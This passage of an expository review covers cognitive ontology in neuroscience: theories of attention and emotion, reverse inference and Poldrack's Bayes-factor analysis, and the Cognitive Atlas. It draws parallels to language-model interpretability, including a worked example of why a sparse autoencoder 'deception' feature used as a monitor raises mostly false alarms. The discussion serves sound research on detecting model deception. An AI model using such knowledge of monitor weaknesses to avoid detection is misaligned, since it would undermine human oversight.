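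The two sides are closer than the title of Hommel's paper implies. Hommel and colleagues want to drop "attention" as a label for a specific functional or neural system, but they want research on selection to continue. Wu can agree that many systems perform the selection. Wu and Hommel's group still differ over whether selection has enough in common from case to case to be worth studying under one heading. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl thinks it does. According to *Virtuous Collective Attention*, he regards attention as the activity of putting some mental contents in the foreground and others in the background. That description fits many cases, but a researcher can't use it to predict whether a finding about looking at moving dots will hold for following an argument.

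### Three theories of emotion

Theorists of basic emotions, such as Paul Ekman and Jaak Panksepp, hold that fear, anger, disgust, sadness, happiness and perhaps a few others are inherited states that cannot be broken down into simpler psychological parts. Many of these theorists expect each emotion to have its own brain circuit. *Specific and segregated changes to the functional connectome* summarises some of their best evidence, which comes from animals. Electrical stimulation deep in the brain produces different emotional behaviours depending on the site, and emotional behaviour survives even severe damage to the cortex.

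Studies of patients seemed to fit this theory. One woman with damage to the amygdala (a small structure deep in the temporal lobe) on both sides of her brain reported no fear when researchers brought her close to snakes and spiders. People with damage to the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, and to the basal ganglia had trouble recognising disgust in others and reported feeling less of it themselves. Together, these cases look like the double dissociations that helped to divide memory into separate kinds.

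Cases of amygdala damage are harder to interpret than the memory cases. One patient who could not recognise fear in photographs of faces was not looking at the eyes, and when Ralph Adolphs and his colleagues told her to look there, she recognised it normally. Her difficulty with fear may therefore have come from a more general problem in picking out important information. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that she and two other people with the same kind of damage panicked when they inhaled air rich in carbon dioxide, so people can evidently feel something very like fear without an amygdala.

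According to psychological construction, the theory associated with Lisa Feldman Barrett, emotions have no dedicated brain circuits. *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012), which Barrett co-authored, describes four ingredients of emotion. The first is core affect, the brain's representation of the state of the body, which people often experience as pleasant or unpleasant and as more or less aroused. The second is conceptualisation, in which the brain uses past experience to make sense of that state. Someone whose heart is racing might interpret it as a symptom of illness, as feeling wound up, or as fear, depending on the situation. The third is language, because emotion words group together instances that otherwise vary a good deal. The fourth is executive attention, which affects which interpretation the brain adopts. All four also contribute to non-emotional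 mental states. Barrett and her colleagues therefore regard fear as a real experience, but one that no part of the brain is dedicated to producing.

Joseph LeDoux's experiments on rats did much to establish the link between fear and the amygdala. A rat hears a tone just before a mild shock, and after a few repetitions it freezes at the tone alone. This learning requires the amygdala, and researchers called the procedure fear conditioning and the pathway a fear circuit. LeDoux later argued that both names were a mistake. The circuit detects threats and organises defensive responses, and can do so in people who report no fear. He proposed the terms "threat conditioning" and "defensive survival circuits", and keeping "fear" for the conscious feeling, which he thinks depends largely on the cortex.

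LeDoux's proposal has practical consequences for drug research. Researchers often test anxiety drugs by checking whether they make rodents less defensive. If the defensive circuit is separate from the feeling of fear, a drug could make a patient less likely to avoid crowds without making her any less frightened in them. LeDoux thinks this helps explain why such drugs have been disappointing. His critics reply that the circuit's activity and the feeling normally occur together, and that reserving "fear" for conscious experience makes fear almost impossible to study in animals.

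### The search for emotions in brain scans

Lindquist and colleagues used published brain scans to test the first theory against the second. They began with four popular proposals that each linked an emotion to a brain region: fear to the amygdala, disgust to the anterior insula, anger to the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), and sadness to part of the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe). They asked whether each region was active whenever its emotion occurred (consistency) and only for that emotion (specificity).

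According to their *Supplementary Materials*, the full database held 656 contrasts from 234 studies, where a contrast is a comparison of brain activity between two conditions. The main analysis used 240 contrasts, from 91 studies published between 1993 and 2007, that compared one of five emotions with a neutral condition in healthy adults. They separated studies in which people felt an emotion from studies in which people perceived one in somebody else's face, body or voice. They also avoided counting every point of activity as separate evidence. One study of sadness reported 15 points and another reported 6, so a simple count would have given the first more than twice the influence.

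None of the four proposals held up in its simple form.

| Region | Expected emotion | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Fear | More consistently active for perceived fear than for other perceived emotions, but not for felt fear; also linked to felt disgust |
| Anterior insula | Disgust | Right side linked to perceived disgust; left side more likely to be active in felt anger |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Anger | One analysis linked the left side to felt anger; others linked both sides to disgust |
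| Anterior cingulate | Sadness | No preference for sadness; a neighbouring area linked to perceived fear |

Some regions responded more often to one emotion than to the rest, but every region active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. Earlier meta-analyses had found a similar pattern in the amygdala. Several reported consistent activity there in studies of fear, but one also found it for happiness and sadness, and another for anger and disgust.

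This is good evidence against the idea that each emotion has its own brain region, especially since Lindquist and colleagues chose methods they thought would favour that idea. It is weaker evidence for psychological construction. They acknowledge that their own theory makes more flexible predictions, because almost any pattern of overlap between emotions would fit it. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, 2022) reports that affect has a common neural basis across categories of emotion. Someone who believes in basic emotions could accept that too, since fear and disgust may share whatever makes them both unpleasant and still differ in other respects.

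The meta-analysis also provides little evidence for or against Panksepp's version of basic emotions. The circuits he proposed run through small structures deep in the brain, such as the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain, which contains several groups of cells that organise different defensive behaviours. Lindquist and colleagues concede that brain imaging is too coarse to show whether a structure like this is specific to an emotion. If separate circuits for rage and fear lay side by side there, scans would show the same region active for both.

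### Decoding emotions from patterns

Some researchers responded by looking for patterns of activity instead of single regions. They train a classifier on brain scans from people in different emotional states, then test whether it can identify the state from scans left out of its training. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* argues that even if the brain has no module for anger, anger might still have a signature spread across many areas, which the older methods were badly suited to finding.

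Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar (2015) induced emotions with films and music, and Heini Saarimäki and colleagues (2016) used short films and mental imagery. In both studies, classifiers trained on brain scans identified emotions better than chance, even in people whose scans were not used in training. The researchers took this as evidence that emotions are distinct in the brain. Their results do rule out the most sceptical view, that emotions are indistinguishable in brain scans.

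Barrett's group does not dispute that such patterns exist. The group's paper *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* looked for patterns that would distinguish five emotions across many studies. It started from the prediction that emotions arise from interactions between networks that also serve attention, memory and other basic processes. But the group denies that such a pattern amounts to a mechanism. A classifier learns whatever separates the categories on average, so no single episode of anger has to show the whole pattern. Patterns from different laboratories also often fail to match.

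Dropsy, an old diagnosis based on swelling, shows that a category can be easy to detect but a poor guide to causes. A classifier trained on photographs could probably learn to recognise swollen patients, but this would not show that heart, liver and kidney disease are one condition. Similarly, to support the theory of basic emotions, researchers would need to show that the pattern for anger reflects a shared cause of angry episodes, not just something angry people tend to have in common.

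One such common factor could be the concept of anger. People in these experiments usually know which emotion a film is meant to produce, and they may be thinking of the word. *More than labels* notes that brain regions that carry information about emotion categories overlap with regions involved in word meaning. If a classifier is partly detecting the concept, its success fits Barrett's theory at least as well as Ekman's, because she holds that concepts help to make the emotion. A proponent of basic emotions can answer that people acquired the concepts by noticing real differences between their feelings.

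*Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* describes a classifier that could decode from brain activity whether people were seeing or hearing a stimulus, but could not identify the emotion above chance when the researchers combined faces, bodies and voices. This counts against the idea that each emotion has a single brain pattern however people encounter it. But the participants were perceiving other people's expressions and perhaps felt very little themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about felt emotion.

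Intervening in the brain should test a mechanism better than reading its activity, but results in people have so far been mixed. Lindquist and colleagues cite studies in which electrical stimulation of the amygdala produced a range of experiences, not just fear. Stimulating the insula produced nausea and bad tastes, which suggest disgust, but also warmth, tingling and feelings of movement. In 2025, *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* still described the field as divided between the view that emotions have their own regions or networks and the view that the brain constructs them from more general ones.

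### Different disputes, different remedies

Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson define emotions by what they do. An emotion, they say, is an internal state that certain situations cause and that in turn causes many changes in behaviour, body and thought. It varies in intensity, is typically good or bad for the animal in some sense, outlasts whatever set it off, and affects how the animal responds to other things. If a fly kept running after a shadow had passed overhead, and ran for longer after several shadows than after one, Adolphs and Anderson would take this as evidence of a state resembling fear. They would treat whether the fly feels anything as a separate question.

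This definition doesn't require a dedicated brain region, so the meta-analysis is not evidence against it. It also lets researchers study emotion in animals that cannot describe their feelings. But the definition may be too broad. Hunger, like fear, varies in strength, is unpleasant, persists and changes how an animal responds to other things, so researchers need another reason to put the two in different categories.

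LeDoux and Adolphs could agree on every fact about a frightened rat, including which cells make it freeze and how long the state lasts, and still disagree about whether they had explained fear. Adolphs and Anderson would say that an account of that state explains a good part of fear. LeDoux would say that it explains defence and leaves fear out. Barrett would ask instead how the brain came to categorise the state as fear. More data on the amygdala will not settle this dispute, because the three theories are about different things.

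In the dispute over attention, by contrast, nearly everyone agrees on the sorts of performance that need explaining, such as finding a face in a crowd or ignoring a distracting sound. But there are many of these, and they seem to depend on different operations. Hommel and Colzato (2015) write in *Learning from history* that attention "falls into very different subfunctions", each of which depends on several processes. Further experiments can help, because researchers can name each operation they isolate. They could still keep "attention" as a general heading after naming them all.

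In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the philosopher Dan Burnston argues that categories such as attention and emotion are rough guides that help researchers notice differences between tasks. In his view, behaviour is explained by how the brain processes information in each task, not by these categories. He therefore proposes a careful classification of tasks. This approach would suit attention fairly well. A researcher could report how silencing the colliculus affects the detection of motion in a cued patch when another patch competes with it, and leave open whether this is "attention". It would help less with emotion, since many people who study fear want to know why it feels as it does, and a feeling is not a task that someone performs well or badly.

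## Can activity in a brain region or a model feature show which mental process is under way?

Lindquist and colleagues found that every brain region active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. More generally, most regions take part in many tasks, and most tasks draw on many regions. Researchers call this a many-to-many mapping. It makes it hard to tell from a scan what somebody's mind is doing. People who study language models have a similar difficulty when they try to tell from an active feature what the model is doing.

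### One region, many tasks

Price and Friston's main example in 2005 was the left posterior lateral fusiform region, the supposed area for word forms. It is more active when people name a picture of an object than when they read the object's name. Identifying word forms can't explain this, because people see words only in the condition with less activity. Price and Friston concluded that no area specialises in written words, and that reading arises from interactions between areas for early vision and areas that take part later.

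In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 imaging experiments from eleven domains, including vision, emotion, language and reasoning. Tasks from nine of the eleven activated a typical region of the cortex. Anderson explains this by "neural reuse", in which evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses, often without ending the old ones. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues mentions an example from primates, in which mechanisms that first served non-social purposes later served social behaviour as well. The scans probably exaggerate the overlap, because they are too coarse to separate neighbouring circuits. But if Anderson is even roughly right, the fusiform region is typical of the cortex.

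Price and Friston hoped to restore a simple mapping between regions and functions by changing how the functions are described. A region's connections to the rest of the brain limit what it can do, so perhaps each region performs one operation that psychologists have described too narrowly. They wanted to give each region a label that fits every task activating it. For the fusiform region they proposed "sensorimotor integration", the combining of perceptual and motor information. With a complete set of such labels, researchers could predict the function from the region and the region from the function.

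Abstract labels sometimes work well. Klein gives the example of a Fourier transform routine that many computer programs share. An image program uses it to find fine detail it can discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. Saying that the routine converts signals into frequencies is accurate for both uses and still informative.

Klein doubts that "sensorimotor integration" is informative in the same way, because nearly all of the cortex integrates perception and movement at some level of description. The label doesn't explain why reading engages the fusiform region rather than another. It also can't help decide between theories of reading, since no plausible theory denies that readers combine what they see with what they do.

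He doesn't think further research would necessarily produce a better label. The pistons in many diesel trucks usually drive the wheels, but when the driver turns on the engine brake, they compress air to slow the truck. Both descriptions are useful. The most general description that covers both is that the pistons change or maintain the truck's speed, but this doesn't distinguish them from anything else under the hood.

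Klein would instead describe what a region does in a particular context, where the context is the network of other regions active with it. If we know that the engine brake is on, we know what the pistons are doing. Likewise, if a region performs a certain function in one network, and a new task engages the same network, we can infer that the region performs that function again.

It is hard to know when two tasks provide the same context. Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues found that part of the fusiform gyrus responds more to faces than to houses, and took this as support for a specialised face module. Alumit Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison but thought of recognising faces and recognising houses as two cases of one process, so they took the difference in activity to show only that faces and houses make different demands on it. Each group had to interpret its scans by assuming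 part of the cognitive ontology that the scans might have helped to test.

### From activity back to process

Reverse inference means concluding from activity in part of a system that a particular mental process is under way. Russell Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) describes an "epidemic" of it in brain imaging. In one study, people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game, and doing so activated the dorsal striatum, which other studies had linked to reward. The researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another group found more activity in the striatum of rats when they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

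Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, known as reverse inference, is logically invalid. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed a car. A wet street is still some evidence of rain, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how much evidence a reverse inference provides.

The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability. Write P(process | activity) for the probability that the process is under way given that the region is active. We can calculate the probability that both are true in two ways: as P(activity) × P(process | activity), or as P(process) × P(activity | process). These must be equal, so dividing both by P(activity) gives

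P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ P(activity)

The region can be active with or without the process, so P(activity) has two parts:

P(activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)

Once we have seen the activity, the odds that the process is under way equal the prior odds multiplied by P(activity | process) ÷ P(activity | no process). This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is the region's selectivity for the process. An ordinary imaging experiment helps us estimate the numerator, since the experimenter engages a process and sees what becomes active. To estimate the denominator, researchers have to look at everything else that activates the region.

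Poldrack did this for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that researchers often associate with language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in the region and counted how many comparisons reported activity inside it.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
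| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (about 19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (about 8.5%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of 2.3. If we start with a probability of 0.5 that a task involves language, seeing activity in the cube raises it to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 counts as weak evidence, and one above 10 as strong.

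The starting probability matters too. Language comparisons made up only 27% of the database, so if we picked a comparison at random and found activity in the cube, the probability that it involved language would be about 45%. A lack of activity would be even weaker evidence, because four out of five language comparisons didn't activate the cube.

Smaller regions gave stronger evidence. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Researchers often equate Broca's area with a stretch of cortex about the size of a 28 mm cube, so reverse inferences about the whole area are probably weaker than Poldrack's main figure suggests. He thought networks of regions might be more selective than single regions, which fits Klein's proposal.

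Researchers can also start from a higher probability by collecting other evidence that the process is under way. Joshua Greene's group inferred from brain activity that some moral dilemmas engage emotion more than others. In the more emotional dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save several others, the group also found that people took longer to approve of the action than to reject it. In the other dilemmas, approval was quicker. Poldrack thinks this strengthens the inference, provided that we accept the slower answers as a sign of emotional conflict. Treating them as such a sign is also a reverse inference, from behaviour to a mental process, and the same formula applies to it.

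Poldrack's numbers were limited by the BrainMap database, which covered only part of the literature and depended on which experiments people had chosen to run and publish. BrainMap also sorted experiments into broad categories such as language, memory and attention, so it could not show whether the cube was selective for some narrower process. Poldrack concluded that strong reverse inferences would need a more detailed cognitive ontology. Larger databases such as Neurosynth later made it easier to estimate selectivity, but researchers still had to choose the categories.

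### The same calculation for a model feature

Suppose that a sparse autoencoder feature is active on 90% of texts about deception and 2% of other texts, and that 1% of all texts are about deception. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are about deception, and the feature is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 198 of the other 9,900. So only 90 of the 288 texts that activate the feature, about 31%, are about deception.

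This feature is far more selective than Poldrack's cube, with a Bayes factor of 45 compared with 2.3. But deception is so rare in the example that even when the feature is active, the text is probably not about deception. That probability depends on how common deception is in the texts. If half the texts in a test set were about deception, about 98% of those that activated the feature would be about deception. If only one text in 10,000 were about deception, the figure would be less than 0.5%. A developer who tested the feature on the first collection and then used it to monitor the second would find that almost all the alarms were false.

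Labelling features from the texts that activate them most strongly can hide this problem. Suppose the 20 strongest activations in the example all come from stories about spies and swindlers. Someone reading those stories would reasonably label the feature "deception", and the label would fit all 20. But it would be wrong for 198 of the 288 texts that activate the feature, and the reader would have seen none of those 198. Reading the strongest examples also wouldn't uncover the ten texts about deception that did not activate the feature.

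A better check would sample activations of every strength, along with texts about deception chosen without looking at the feature. This might show that the label is accurate only for strong activations. If 60 of the 100 deception texts passed some higher threshold, and only ten of the others did, then about 86% of the texts above the threshold would be about deception, but 40 deception texts would be missed. Researchers can do this far more easily with a model than with a brain. Poldrack had to rely on other people's published experiments, but anyone with access to a model's activations can run as many texts through it as their computing budget allows.

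The other 198 texts might also have something in common with deception if, for example, they describe people keeping secrets or bluffing at cards. The feature may then correspond to a broader category that English has no word for, as Price and Friston suspected of the fusiform region. But Klein's objection applies here too, because a researcher could widen the label to "dealings between people" to fit all 288 texts, and that label would fit hundreds of other features just as well.

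Even an accurate label describes only what activates the feature. A model's "deception" feature may stay active while the model summarises a spy novel, even though it isn't deceiving anyone. To say that the model itself is deceiving someone, a researcher would need to know how the feature affects the rest of the computation.

### Information that is present but unused

Machine learning researchers have drawn on neuroscience's experience with this problem. In 2024, He and colleagues warned that a classifier trained on internal activity may mislead in several ways. It may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, or, if it is powerful enough, compute the property itself even though the system being studied never does. Even if the information is present, the system may not need it for the task. They point out that regions of the prefrontal cortex are active when people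 deceive others, but neuroscientists still debate whether deception depends on those regions.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe several such gaps between observation and explanation, with examples from both fields. To illustrate the gap between information being present in the brain and being used, they cite a 2018 experiment by Tijl Grootswagers and two colleagues. Classifiers could read the category of an object that people were looking at from activity in much of the visual system. But when the researchers used the same classifiers to predict how people behaved when categorising the objects, only some of the representations were predictive.

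This result is still a correlation, although a more relevant one than decoding alone. The experiments on the superior colliculus came closer to testing whether the brain uses the information, because the monkeys often failed to report a change in motion that their visual cortex still registered.

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a language model uses information about linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, by deleting that information. They trained a linear probe to identify a property from the model's activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a linear probe could no longer identify the property. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. The probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much the model depended on it.

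Selectivity can also be a poor guide to importance. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on artificial networks in which a unit's selectivity sometimes did little to predict how much the network's performance depended on that unit. They also cite prefrontal cortex recordings from which researchers could still decode task details after excluding the individually selective neurons. A search for units with clear labels could therefore miss much of the relevant activity, though Hu and colleagues note that changing an interpretable unit sometimes changes what a network does.

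### Causal relevance and causal role

If removing a component changes behaviour, the component is causally relevant, but the operation it performs may still be unknown. For example, removing either a car's battery or a headlight's bulb makes the headlight go out, although the battery supplies power and the bulb produces light.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with zebra finches. Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced a brain region involved in song, which immediately disrupted the birds' singing. But after permanent damage to the same region, the birds sang badly for a while and then recovered. Otchy and colleagues concluded that the sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, which could produce the song without the region once they had settled. From the temporary silencing alone, researchers might have concluded that the region produces part of the song.

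The colliculus experiments are open to a similar doubt because they also used temporary silencing and recorded from only a few areas. H.M.'s case doesn't have this weakness, since his memory never recovered in the decades after his operation.

In language models, removing a component can instead lead researchers to underestimate its importance. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads, the units within a layer that each carry out their own attention operation. Later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied from one text to the next. Some of this compensation came from a routine rescaling step near the end of the model, so it doesn't always mean the model has a backup for the missing head. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so it had no chance to relearn anything.

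Hu and colleagues recommend testing a component's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs, then predicting from that which later activity will change, how and when, and what will stay the same. Learning how several components work together takes further experiments. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons on both sides of a motor area showed activity that predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended. Apparently either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

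Hu and colleagues turn these lessons into five principles, plus a preliminary one: check how far a result depends on the way someone measured it. In language models, for instance, the apparent importance of a component can vary with the kind of disruption and with the measure of its effect. The five principles ask researchers

1. to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis;
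2. to separate information that is present from information that is used;
3. to separate causal relevance from causal role;
4. to find out how the roles depend on one another;
5. to see what stays the same across conditions and models, and then reconsider the first choice.

Some evidence from language models supports the last principle. The algorithm that a group of components carries out can stay fairly constant as a model trains or grows, even when different components take it over. Learned features, by contrast, can differ from one sparse autoencoder to the next. The principles are mostly sensible scientific practice and don't settle which mental categories to use, but they do make it harder to infer directly from an active feature that the model is deceiving us.

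Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object that in many studies, researchers find a component that affects a behaviour and treat that finding as an explanation. In research they cite on how a GPT model recalls facts, certain layers appeared to carry the factual information, but this did not mean that changing those layers was an effective way to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers had misdescribed what the layers do because they had never spelled out, step by step, how the model produces its answer. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits were, but they understood what each part contributed only after someone proposed a sequence of steps for the parts to carry out.

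### Neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether their methods give the right answer about a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in early home computers such as the Apple I, and is nearly identical to the processor in an Atari games console. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracks the state of each of its roughly 3,500 transistors, and chose three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

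First they imitated lesion studies by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of the three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it needs the operation that the damage has spoiled. A neuroscientist might be tempted to call a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", but no part of the chip is devoted to that game.

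They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that prefer a certain kind of image. They found several with a strong preference, but knew from the chip's design that none of the five they presented was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. Someone labelling transistors by what activates them would have mislabelled these five.

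Other methods did somewhat better. One tests whether past activity in one part of the chip helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are important, but finding them did not reveal how the chip carries out an instruction.

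Jonas and Kording conclude that more data alone won't lead to an understanding of the brain. Their experiment supports this well, since they could record everything in the chip and change any part of it. The result also matters for language models, because researchers have the same complete access to a model's activations and weights.

The lesion results are also a reason for some caution about double dissociations. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation, but neither game has a mechanism of its own. The dissociation shows only that the games don't depend on exactly the same parts. The case for dividing memory is stronger because that division held up reasonably well across many tasks, whereas Jonas and Kording did not expect their lesions' effects to carry over to other games.

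The chip result doesn't show that neuroscience's methods fail on brains. A brain is far more specialised than this chip, and one neuron typically has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. Damage to a single transistor is also a poor analogy for the loss of a whole brain structure. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling something larger, such as the console's graphics chip, might show roughly which part does what. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a neat hierarchy of modules like a processor's, so an engineer's account of the chip may be the wrong model for explaining the brain.

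The study also sets a higher standard than revising a category requires. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how the parts of the chip work together to compute. Scoville and Milner didn't know how the hippocampus works, which neuroscientists still debate, but their patients showed that people can lose the ability to form new lasting memories and still perceive and reason.

Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip run one operation at a time. They also say that if they had known in advance that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They recommend testing new methods on systems that people already understand, which interpretability researchers can do with small artificial networks. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a program that translates a known algorithm into the weights of a transformer,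 so that a researcher can check whether a method recovers the algorithm. A method that passes such a test may still fail on networks that learn from data, which are much less tidy.

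## What have the Cognitive Atlas and later data-driven projects achieved?

In 2006 Poldrack called for a more detailed cognitive ontology, and two years later he and several colleagues began to build one, the Cognitive Atlas. It is a public website that lists the mental processes psychologists study and the tasks they use to measure them. Other researchers have since used large collections of scans, articles and test scores to check whether the data support such categories, or to derive different ones.

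### Concepts, tasks and contrasts

The Cognitive Atlas's designers took their inspiration from the Gene Ontology, a database of the parts and processes of cells. In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) report that the database's curators had linked its entries to the products of particular genes about two million times. A biologist with a list of genes can use these links to find out which processes those genes tend to take part in. But psychologists lack the broad agreement that biologists have about what their entries refer to. Poldrack and Yarkoni quote four published definitions of working memory, which differ over whether it stores information, uses it, or gives other processes access to it.

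*The Cognitive Atlas* (Poldrack, Kittur and colleagues, 2011) dealt with this partly by giving concepts and tasks separate entries. A concept is something unobservable that a theory proposes, such as working memory. A task is a procedure, such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell the name of another colour. Nearly everyone agrees about what the Stroop task is, even if they disagree about what it measures. In practice, researchers often conflate concepts and tasks. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract, and anyone who uses that phrase assumes that the task measures working memory.

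Relations connect the entries. One concept can be a kind of another, as declarative memory is a kind of memory, or part of another, and a task can descend from an earlier task. The most useful relation for experimenters is "measured by", which connects a concept to a contrast within a task. Every Stroop trial involves looking, choosing and responding, so we can learn little about any one process from a person's average speed on the whole task. Subtracting the time people take when the word and the colour match from the time they take when the two conflict should leave the extra time needed to handle the conflict.

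The subtraction works only if the conflict adds one process and leaves the others unchanged, and Poldrack and Yarkoni think this assumption is often false. For example, asking people to press a button when a picture appears probably also makes them watch the screen more closely. Recording the contrast lets a critic see exactly which comparison a claim depends on, but it doesn't solve this problem.

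The designers expected disagreement and tried to accommodate it. Users with an account can dispute a definition or a relation, and curators can split a term into senses with separate entries. "Behavioral inhibition" already had two senses in 2011. Poldrack, Kittur and colleagues suggested that working memory might need three: holding information in mind, manipulating it, and remembering details of a task that change over time. Researchers had studied the third in rats running through mazes.

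### The entry for working memory

The Cognitive Atlas still has a single definition of working memory, which describes keeping goal-relevant information active and updating it, in a form that has limited capacity and resists interference. The wording is almost identical to a definition in *Working Memory*, the proceedings of a workshop that the US National Institute of Mental Health held for its Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). RDoC is a framework for studying mental disorders through basic functions such as memory and reward. The entry therefore reflects a consensus among one group of experts, but it combines meanings that the designers of the Atlas had considered separating.

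The entry lists 24 tasks that contributors say measure working memory. These five give an idea of the range.

| Task | Contrast or score | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| n-back | 3-back minus 1-back | People spot items that match the one shown three steps earlier, compared with one step earlier |
| Delayed nonmatch to sample | Delay minus no delay | After a gap, the subject chooses the object that differs from the one shown before |
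| Forward digit span | Longest correct sequence | People repeat a string of digits in order |
| Motor fMRI task | Cue | A signal tells people which part of the body to move |
| Behavioral rating inventory of executive function | Inconsistency scale | A check on whether someone answered similar questions in similar ways |

The n-back contrast follows the designers' plan well, since people watch and respond in both conditions but have to remember more in one. Some psychologists still doubt that the n-back measures working memory. The last two rows are hard to defend. Reading a cue may take a little working memory, but so does almost everything people do in a scanner, and the inconsistency scale measures whether questionnaire answers are trustworthy.

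Mishkin used the kind of test in the second row to study lasting memory in monkeys. A person could keep the object in mind for a few seconds, but would probably need lasting memory over several minutes. "Delay minus no delay" covers both cases. Digit span appears in the list under four different names, which is the sort of confusion the Atlas was supposed to clear up.

In 2011 the Atlas had 708 concepts, 196 tasks and fewer than 900 relations, and its designers admitted that most of the definitions would not satisfy an expert. By 2022 it described more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks, according to *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*. Contributors have thus added far more tasks than concepts.

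The Cognitive Atlas is still growing, though slowly. Its task list includes a large batch from July 2023 and single entries from November 2025, December 2025 and March 2026. Many of the newer entries listed as tasks are questionnaires, and one is optogenetic stimulation, a technique for switching neurons on or off with light. The copy of the full ontology on BioPortal, a public library of such vocabularies, was last uploaded in February 2021, according to BioPortal's *Cognitive Atlas Ontology* page.

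Most users treat the Atlas as a source of standard labels. *Appendix III* of a draft of BIDS, a common format for sharing brain data, mentions a field for the Atlas's task names. *The Experiment Factory*, a collection of ready-made online experiments, lets researchers search for tasks by the concepts the tasks are supposed to measure. BioPortal's *Cognitive Task Ontology* (2025) links the Atlas's tasks to a separate set of tags for events within an experiment, so that people can search data labelled with only one of the two systems. These uses make data easier to find and combine, but they don't require the Atlas's concepts to correspond to kinds, just as a library catalogue can be useful even if its headings are arbitrary.

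### Can brain scans tell the old terms apart?

Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues tested some of the concepts themselves in *Towards an Ontology of Cognitive Control* (2010). Psychologists use "cognitive control" for the ability to direct thought and action towards a goal, and often divide it into components such as working memory, response selection, response inhibition and task switching. The team took brain maps from studies of these components in the BrainMap database and trained a classifier to identify which component each map came from. If two terms name different processes with different neural bases, the classifier should distinguish their maps.

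The classifier could distinguish some components but not others. Task switching was hard to tell apart from other components. Lenartowicz and colleagues took this as a sign that the terms may not all be equally real. The obvious revision would be to merge task switching with whichever components the classifier confused it with.

A classifier's success or failure at separating two terms does not settle whether they name distinct processes. The maps may be too coarse to separate two real processes. Laboratories also use the same tasks to study different concepts. In 2008 Fred Sabb and colleagues searched the literature on cognitive control and found that every task associated with it was also associated with at least one of the other terms. If one laboratory labels a task "switching" and another labels it "inhibition", no classifier could separate the terms, however distinct the processes are.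 A classifier could also separate two terms just because their tasks use different pictures or buttons.

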